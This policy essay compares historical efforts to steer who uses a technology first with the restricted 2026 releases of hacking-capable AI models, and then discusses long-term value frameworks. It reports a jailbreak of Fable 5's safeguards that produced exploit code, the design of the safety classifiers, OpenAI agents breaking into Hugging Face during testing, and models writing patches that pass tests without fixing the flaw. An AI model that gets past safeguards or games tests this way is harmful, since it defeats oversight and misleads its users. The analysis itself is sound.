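American law let people in the United States use any encryption they liked, but Cold War rules limited what companies could export. Brookings' *A Brief History of U.S. Encryption Policy* explains that these limits became a serious problem in the early 1990s, when web browsers began to include encryption. Companies that wanted to sell abroad had to make weaker versions, called *export-grade*.

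Some of these versions used 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in less than 13 days, and a thousand such computers can do it in about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key, a common strong alternative, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many values.

The law professor Michael Froomkin, in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996), thought that export controls probably also slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States, although nobody there needed permission to use it. Companies preferred to sell one product in every market, which gave them a reason to sell Americans the same weak encryption that they could export.

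The government also tried to influence which kind of strong encryption people would adopt. In 1993 the National Security Agency announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls well. The government would hold a copy of its key, however, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. If telephone makers had adopted Clipper before anything else, encryption that the police could open might have become standard.

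Hardly anyone wanted the Clipper chip. According to The Register, the cryptographer Matt Blaze believes Clipper was doomed from the start, partly because a special chip was expensive and inconvenient. Each one cost about $30 once programmed, and its design had flaws that would have been difficult to fix. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was instead the industry's warning that the policy would hold back American technology companies abroad. The two explanations are largely compatible, since a foreign customer had no reason to pay extra for a product that American investigators could open when a local company could sell one that they couldn't.

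Export controls on encryption faced the same difficulty. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and programmers anywhere could turn it into software that others could copy freely. Clinton loosened the rules in 1996 after companies complained about lost sales, and the government relaxed them much further in January 2000. By then the controls had probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, mostly affecting people who used whatever encryption came with their browser, while foreign intelligence services and careful criminals could get strong encryption anyway.

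The weak versions caused trouble for much longer than the policy lasted. A foreign browser with export-grade encryption had to be able to connect to an American website, so programmers taught web servers to accept weak keys. After 2000 there was little need for this, but many servers kept the option so that old software would still work, as Tinani explains in *Logjam*. In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, showed how an attacker could exploit it even when both the browser and the server were capable of strong encryption:

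1. The attacker gets into a position on the network between the browser and the server.
2. The attacker alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. The server agrees and sends weak 512-bit values. It doesn't sign its choice of method, so the browser can't tell that anybody has changed the request.
4. The attacker breaks the weak encryption and reads or changes everything that follows.

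The last step was fast because many servers used the same large prime number, and most of the work depended only on that number. After a week of computing for one prime, Adrian and colleagues needed about a minute to break any connection that used it. According to their slides, 8.4% of the secure sites among the world's million most popular still accepted this type of export-grade encryption in April 2015. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% shared a single prime, so a week of computing exposed about 7% of all the secure sites in that group.

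Browser makers soon began rejecting the weak values, and Threatpost later reported that only about 1% of servers still supported them. Threatpost also judged that only advanced attackers were likely to manage such an attack, so the damage may have been small. But a rule that the government had largely abandoned in 2000 was still making websites less safe fifteen years later.

### Buying the first chips

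The American government influenced the first uses of *integrated circuits*, or chips, by paying for them, without restricting anyone's access. These chips put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. Missiles and spacecraft needed light, reliable electronics, and a historian in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) says the Department of Defense would pay almost anything for them. The article credits two decisions with getting chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use chips from Fairchild, a California company. Soon afterwards, the Air Force chose chips to guide its Minuteman II missile.

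History of Computer Communications gives the sales for each year. The last column here is total purchases minus government purchases, using its figures.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
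| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's share fell every year even though it kept buying more, because other buyers' purchases grew faster, in large part because prices fell. The Computer History Museum's *1962* says that the Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each. By 1969 a basic chip cost $1.58, according to a passage reposted in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*. That is a poor source for an exact price, but if it is roughly right, the price had fallen by more than 90%.

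Early orders matter so much because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply by making them. Suppose that a chip costs $30 to make after the first 10,000, that the cost falls by a quarter every time total output doubles, and that commercial buyers won't pay more than $3. The cost reaches about $3 after eight doublings, when manufacturers have made 2.56 million chips. Until then, either someone has to pay more than commercial buyers will, or manufacturers have to sell at a loss and hope to survive until the cost comes down. In the early 1960s, NASA and the Air Force were willing to pay the higher price.

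There are signs that commercial use would have followed soon anyway. *Electronics* (May 1964) listed RCA, Westinghouse and General Electric among the computer makers that could already produce their own chips. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military's share of 1964 sales at about 65% and industry's at 33%, and Stewart-Warner sold 90% of its output to industry. This military share is much lower than the 85% in the table, possibly because the magazine averaged the companies' percentages without weighting them by company size.

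But the commercial market of 1964 wasn't independent of the military one. Fairchild sold cheap industrial chips that, by its own account, differed from its military chips only in the range of temperatures they could stand, so its industrial customers benefited from experience the government had paid for. Without the government's orders, commercial use would probably have come a few years later, rather than decades later. Even a short delay would have mattered in a market growing this fast. Other buyers spent $426 million on chips between 1962 and 1968. If their purchases had run two years behind, they would have spent $99 million by the end of 1968.

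### The four cases compared

| Effort | Did it change the first users or uses? | How long did the change last? | Was the eventual outcome different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace | Yes. Many countries got reactors and training for civilian use | Decades | Probably. Suppliers gained influence over weapons programmes, but some of their help made weapons easier to build |
| Selective availability | Partly. Civilians without correction equipment got a poor signal | About ten years, less for those who used corrections | Hardly at all |
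| Encryption controls | Partly. Ordinary products had weak encryption, and almost nobody adopted Clipper | Several years | Strong encryption spread anyway, but weak options stayed in web servers until at least 2015 |
| Government chip purchases | Yes. Missiles and spacecraft came before most commercial uses | About five years as the main buyer | Chips would have come anyway, probably later |

Influence lasted longest where people needed something scarce that they couldn't make themselves. A country with a nuclear power station needs fuel regularly, and few countries can make it, so suppliers could set new conditions in the 1970s for programmes that had started in the 1950s. The United States also controlled something scarce, its GPS satellites, but it withheld only the correct time from civilians, and anyone with a receiver at a known location could work that out.

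*Ease of copying* mattered most for encryption. One programmer could write a strong encryption program that a million people could use, so restricting American companies mainly determined whose program people used. Chips were harder to copy, because a company that knew how one worked still needed a factory that could make it reliably. Manufacturers with government contracts had an advantage until others gained similar experience.

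Influence also lasted where the first users left behind something that others relied on. The Apollo and Minuteman orders paid for production experience that later benefited commercial customers. Nuclear suppliers helped to build a system of treaties and inspections that still exists. Selective availability left almost nothing behind, since the government could remove it overnight and every receiver then worked better. People can also come to rely on a bad choice, as they did with export-grade encryption. Server operators kept the weak option long after they had stopped needing it because they were afraid of breaking old software. This weakened websites in 2015, which nobody in Washington had intended.

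### Where the comparisons with AI fail

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers has some of the power of a nuclear fuel supplier, because it can cut off a customer who misuses the model. But reactors are large, easy to watch and useless without fuel. A customer who downloads the weights of a comparable model doesn't need the supplier again, and nobody can inspect every computer that might be running it. The nuclear suppliers' method therefore suits AI only while the best open-weight model is clearly worse than the developer's.

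Selective availability resembles releasing a weakened model to the public while giving selected users the full version. The American military could keep that up for ten years because civilians had no other signal that was as good and as widely available, whereas the developer of Mythos Preview had a rival close behind within weeks. Differential GPS could correct the weakened civilian signal because all receivers in an area had the same error, so one correction worked for all of them. Someone who finds a way around one model's safeguards can also share it widely, but the developer can change the safeguards, and the method may not work on the next model.

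Encryption is a good comparison for open-weight models, which people can copy almost as easily as a program, but a poor one for the most advanced models. A student with a textbook could write strong encryption software in the 1990s, while training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of scarce chips. Export controls on those chips may therefore delay a rival for longer than export controls on software did. A temporary restriction is also easier to justify for a model that can break into other people's computers than it was for strong encryption, which mainly protects the person who uses it. Allowing only weak encryption left honest people exposed.

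The main difference from the chip purchases is the size of the private market. The government was the only chip customer in 1962, but AI companies already sell to so many businesses and individuals that one more government order for a coding assistant would hardly change what they build. A government could still be the decisive early customer for a product like the tool for isolating old hospital machines, but it would have to keep buying until a small rural hospital could afford it.

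## What happened when first access to AI models was restricted in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government each tried to control who would use new AI models first, because the models had become very good at breaking into computers. The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, and 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These waits were short compared with the roughly ten years for which the American military degraded the civilian GPS signal. But in late November Anthropic and OpenAI were still reserving their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved users.

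### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, together with a programme for its first users. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic chose all of these organisations, and many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

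They could use it for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. This work included finding flaws, examining programs without their source code, and *penetration testing*, in which a security team simulates an attack to see how far it gets. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

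Mythos Preview's first finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers of both programs had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

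On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On June 9 it released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. So the restriction on general use lasted nine weeks, but the partners kept their head start in hacking until November, when Moonshot published a comparable open-weight model.

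### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants had to prove their identity, and those who wanted more access had to show that they did defensive work. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests than the public model it was based on and could help analyse a program without its source code.

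OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted clear criteria that a computer could eventually apply. Anthropic had instead looked for organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. OpenAI's method is better for a small security firm that would not be chosen for a list of fifty. But its identity check only establishes who somebody is, so a criminal with a clean record and a real job could pass it.

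OpenAI also had less at stake in April, because GPT-5.4 was already public and the company limited only who could use it with looser safeguards. It released GPT-5.5 later that month, and on May 7 it began a limited preview of a specialised version, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

### The June order

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a place among the first users. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its text. Trump told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary arrangement with this sequence:

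1. A developer asks the government whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to have the model next.

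The order ruled out requiring a licence to release models. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to check reported flaws, decide which mattered most and distribute fixes.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

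Ten days later the government used compulsory powers. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 became public. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

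Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors would use such jailbreaks to misuse the models.

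Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that watch each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. A minor jailbreak unlocks only these harmless requests, a narrow harmful one obtains one kind of dangerous help, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Anthropic classed Amazon's method as minor. It said every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

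If that is right, turning off Fable 5 made almost no difference to anyone who wanted this particular help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models pose. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

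The government's best argument is that officials couldn't be sure on June 12 that the method would stay narrow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But that is true of every developer's models, and the directive applied only to Anthropic's. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April, described Mythos as a cyber weapon and got everyone worried, though Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning.

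Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a transparent process set out in law and had given no details of the danger in its letter. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release.

The restriction ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who used a model than about what it would refuse. Foreign partners were still waiting on July 9, when Quartz (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was available only to a narrow set of American organisations.

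To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It promised to give government evaluators more early access to future models, and to provide dedicated staff and computing power for their tests. It also proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points: how much they add to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's method would presumably have scored very low on the first point.

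### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approval list

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to only about 20 organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". The Associated Press described them as customers whom the administration had approved, and Quartz described a "government-curated access list". These accounts differ on whether OpenAI or the government made the final decision. OpenAI didn't name the partners at the time, and its announcement gave no criteria for choosing them.

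The June order had called for joint selection, but agencies hadn't finished designing the process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, but reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

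OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders. It accepted the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries. They approved a general release on July 9.

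Thirteen days gives defenders very little time to repair anything. The wait makes more sense as time for testing, and officials had asked for it so that agencies could evaluate the model. But those officials were deciding when a company could sell its main product while the administration was discussing taking a stake in that company, as Altman confirmed. Even if neither matter affected the other, competitors have reason to want the rules in writing.

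### The tiers in force by autumn

By autumn both companies had replaced one-off lists with standing access tiers. In August OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who use it to review code, study malicious software and respond to break-ins. Red adds specialised models for developing attacks and testing systems.

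In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as ways to get past a login, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests and the Blue version with 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue if they verify their identity and use a physical security key, but normally only organisations can get Red. An approved security firm may test a hospital's systems with the hospital's permission, but it can't pass its access on to the hospital.

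OpenAI tightened access with Astra, the first model it rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. On September 1, the company warned that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced security features (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate repairs. Limits on customers also don't cover a developer's own tests. In July, while OpenAI had its usual safeguards turned off for testing, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

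On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a three-tier system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers several models, and security teams apply for the level of access they need. Existing Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Biologists have a separate route, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with the $25 Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

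| What was restricted | Who chose the first users | Main criterion | Permitted uses | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April 7 | Anthropic | How many people depend on the organisation's software | Finding and repairing flaws, testing defences | Nine weeks until Fable 5, which had safeguards |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 14 | OpenAI | Verified identity and defensive work | Defensive security | Never public; newer restricted models followed |
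| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | The government, then Anthropic with its approval | Nationality, then being an approved American organisation | None at first, then defensive security with Mythos 5 | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 26 | OpenAI and the government | Not stated | General work through OpenAI's programming tools | 13 days |
| Astra's strongest security features, from September | OpenAI | Stronger verification and separate approval | Authorised testing and research | Still in force in late November |

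### How many flaws people fixed

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June. Outsiders can't check how many the partners fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix much of their own software without announcing where they learned of each flaw. Anthropic does publish a list of the flaws that Anthropic itself has found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed that list since the spring.

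| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported but not marked fixed | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the flaws reported to them by May, and about 4% by November. Between September and November, the number of reports awaiting a fix rose by 2,770, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Openwall (2026) quotes the May figures for reports and fixes, and the total for that month comes from VulnCheck. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count for November.

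Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer, because somebody had to check them first. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic responded by offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that this service shifts the work of checking findings to the maintainers. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, decided that 19 of the 34 reports published about their software didn't describe security flaws. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. VulnCheck doubts that figure because the ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports.

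KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's data, accepts part of the criticism but finds that another part rests on a misreading. The ledger omits everything that partners repair in their own products, which may well be most of what Glasswing achieved, and it counts only the fixes Anthropic knows about. Duplicates are real flaws that more than one person found, so they alone don't disprove the 94.2% figure.

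The number of fixes is also low because some were always going to take a long time. OpenAI reported in April that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 217, because OpenAI counted contributions across everyone who used its tool, whereas Anthropic counted repairs by the open-source maintainers it had sent reports to. Neither figure measures how many of the flaws a criminal would have found.

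### Access without enough people

Many security experts think the shortage of repairs matters more than who has the best model. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports this view from October, and Anthropic made a similar point in June. The critics go further, arguing that an organisation without the staff, money or time to make repairs gains little from being chosen early.

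A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of money isn't the only problem. If each of the 4,866 waiting reports took a skilled programmer 8 hours to check, repair and test, the total would be about 39,000 hours, or a year's work for 22 people. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost about $3.3 million, slightly less than Anthropic donated in April. But the work is spread across hundreds of separate projects (281 already had reports in May), and many repairs need someone who knows that project's code, often a volunteer with another job.

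Most of Anthropic's later help has been in credits. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to repair flaws and partly to automate more of the work. Credits pay for use of the model, which these projects could already get cheaply or free, but they don't cover maintainers' living costs. They would be more useful if models could repair flaws without much supervision.

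Models don't yet seem able to repair serious software flaws reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws, using the reduced safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic give approved defenders. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else, and few repairs met that standard. The models often closed one route and left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and they didn't test Mythos. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write repairs, but large software companies have engineers to check the results.

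The June order contains the government's answer to the critics. The clearinghouse was supposed to coordinate repairs, and Trump told officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists. But the grant money he asked them to look for was for people developing better ways of using AI to detect flaws, when detection was already far ahead of repair.

### More flaws, more repairs and more attacks

Other people were also finding flaws much faster in 2026. In August Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of publicly recorded flaws had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year. Clubic reported that by mid-November more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Anthropic's researchers received credit for only 442 of them, or roughly 0.5%. Partners may have found many others with Mythos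 and recorded them under their own names.

Of those 442 flaws, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited. Maintainers may have fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them or, as VulnCheck suspects, most may not have been worth exploiting.

Organisations had trouble keeping up with the repairs. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Installing a repair in a hurry can break a working system. A series of American systems failed in November, and the director of national intelligence attributed one of the failures, an outage at the National Security Agency, to urgent patching. The Associated Press reported no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

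On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The centre said they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

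The rise in attacks began two months before Moonshot published a model comparable to Mythos, so attackers didn't need one. This suggests that early access to the best flaw-finding model isn't enough to protect defenders. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's security updates is exposed to these attacks, whoever gets the next model first. The resale of access also shows that a developer's identity checks matter after the first day, because one dishonest customer can supply many criminals.

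### What comparison would show whether restriction helped

Judging the effect of the restrictions requires comparing outcomes for defenders who had early access and similar defenders who had to wait. Attacks rose in the same year that developers restricted their models, but they might have risen more without the restrictions. Counting repaired flaws is also not enough, since some would have been repaired anyway and there is no record of the break-ins that repairs prevented.

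Suppose 100 organisations get a model early and 100 similar ones have to wait. Each group suffers 40 break-ins in the six months before attackers get a comparable model. In the next six months, the early group suffers 44 and the waiting group 60. The difference suggests that early access prevented 16 break-ins. Someone who looked only at the early group would see a 10% rise and might call the programme a failure.

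The figure of 16 would be too low if the early group includes a company whose operating system both groups use, because its repairs also protect the waiting group. If attackers moved from the early group to the waiting group, 16 would be too high. For instance, if each group would have suffered 54 break-ins without the programme, it prevented 10 in the early group but added 6 in the waiting group, a net reduction of only 4.

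The groups being compared also have to be alike. Anthropic chose its first partners because they were unusually important, so they differ from the 150 organisations that joined in June. When a developer has more suitable applicants than it can admit at once, it could give the most critical ones access immediately and choose the rest by lottery. The developer would learn a lot by comparing the lottery's winners with its losers, who would join a few months later. Someone would still have to record when each organisation got the model, when it repaired each flaw and whether anyone broke in, and victims often prefer to keep break-ins quiet.

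The June directive probably had too small an effect on repairs by Anthropic's partners to measure. They lost Mythos 5, but the directive didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so they could presumably continue with Mythos Preview. The loss might otherwise have served as a natural experiment, because it was sudden and unrelated to the partners' own security, and American organisations regained access before foreign ones did.

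GPT-5.5 is a better comparison, though still a weak one. OpenAI released it to the public in late April, and it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws. If keeping such a model private were the only thing preventing a surge in attacks, exploitation should have risen sharply soon after the release. VulnCheck saw no such rise in the first half of the year. But GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's public version had safeguards, and the half-year ended only about ten weeks after its release. The lack of a sharp rise is some evidence that Anthropic could have released a safeguarded version of Mythos Preview sooner, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model without safeguards in April.

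## Can the effects of early choices last for generations?

Some people who try to influence the first uses of AI hope for effects that last for centuries. No trial can measure such effects, though one could show whether early access reduced break-ins at hospitals over six months. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel explained why lasting effects are hard to achieve even with a very important technology. He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well, and doubted that the man could have done much that would have a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. He thought the same of people who worked early on electricity, steel or the wheel.

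A technology can change the world without giving anybody much choice about how. Garfinkel was answering people who reason that working on AI must be a good way to influence the far future because AI will change the world enormously. He thought people should look for something that could go either way, that will probably stay as it is once settled, and whose consequences they can judge in advance.

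### Lasting and foreseeable

An effect can be lasting or foreseeable without being both. George Stephenson's choice of railway gauge has lasted almost two centuries, but he couldn't have known whether it would be good for people in 2026, and it makes little difference to most of them. By contrast, a landowner who fed his village through the winter of 1780 knew what good he was doing, but nobody could trace its effects now.

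Garfinkel mentioned several cases that people offer as examples of lasting choices. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789, and its framers got much of what they wanted from it, such as elected government with divided powers. But they also protected the slave trade until 1808, and abolishing slavery took a civil war and an amendment in 1865. People fighting in the Second World War could foresee that a Nazi victory would be terrible, but the war ended only about eighty years ago, which is a short time compared with the periods that interest Garfinkel's audience.

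Religions have lasted longest, some for thousands of years, although their founders could hardly have predicted what followers would do in their name. Attempts to settle which religion people follow have had very uneven results. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. By contrast, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It seems easier to destroy something permanently than to make it last.

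Garfinkel added that people rarely know what they should want to make permanent. If a well-meaning British parliament of 1780 had made its best ideas permanent, most adults in Britain would still be unable to vote.

### Ord's framework for comparing lasting changes

Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to compare such changes. He draws a curve showing how valuable humanity's existence is at each moment, from now until its end. He leaves open what counts as value, but assumes that it makes sense to add up the value of different times and that a benefit isn't worth less just because it comes later. If *v*(*t*) is the value per year at time *t*, and humanity has *T* years left, the total value of the future is the area under the curve:

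*V* = ∫₀ᵀ *v*(*t*) d*t* = (average value per year) × *T*.

The value of a change to the future is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one. Ord finds that for small changes, this difference depends on only a few quantities. In the table, *v*now, *v*end and *v*avg are the value per year now, at the end, and on average.

| Change | What it does | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | Everything happens *d* years sooner | (*v*end − *v*now) × *d* |
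| Advancement, end date moves | Everything happens *d* years sooner, including the end | −*v*now × *d* |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | Progress runs *g* times as fast from now on | (*v*end − *v*avg) × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* |
| Speed-up, end date moves | Progress runs *g* times as fast, and so does the approach of the end | −*v*avg × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* |
| Gain | Every future year is better by a fixed amount *b* | *b* × *T* |
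| Enhancement | Every future year is *k* times as good | (*k* − 1) × *v*avg × *T* |
| Better chance of survival | The chance of surviving a danger now is *s* times as high | (*s* − 1) × *v*avg × *T* |

For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% makes *s* equal to 1.0125, which adds 1.25% to the expected value of the whole future. The formula for an advancement doesn't contain *T*, so an advancement is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless the extra time lets people reach greater heights.

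Suppose the first users bring forward by 10 years a medical treatment that provides 1 unit of benefit a year. This adds 10 units in total, because the world would have had the treatment after those 10 years anyway. Now suppose somebody improves an institution in a way that adds 0.01 units a year. If the improvement lasts 10,000 years, it adds 100 units, ten times as much as the treatment.

But the improvement has to survive. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody undoes it, it lasts about 100 years on average and adds only 1 unit. To match the early treatment, that chance has to be down to about 0.1% a year, which few human institutions have managed.

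The action also has to be something that nobody would have done later. Ord thinks many apparent gains fail this test, including most scientific discoveries. He also applies it to revolutions. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the earliest farmers probably only made it start sooner. The phonetic alphabet, by contrast, appeared only once. Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it hadn't begun as it did. An action passes the test most easily if it saves something irreplaceable from destruction.

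### Why the end date matters

Most of the benefits of a head start are good things happening sooner, such as defenders preventing break-ins a few months earlier. Ord shows in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that whether bringing good things forward does harm depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose the world is worth 100 units a year now and will be worth 300 a year just before humanity ends, and that somebody brings all progress forward by one year. If an asteroid or the dying sun will end humanity on a fixed date, people skip one year at today's level and get an extra year at the final level, a gain of 200. But if humanity will end when it invents some fatal weapon, the weapon also arrives a year sooner. People then reach the better years earlier but don't get any more of them, so skipping a year at today's level is a loss of 100.

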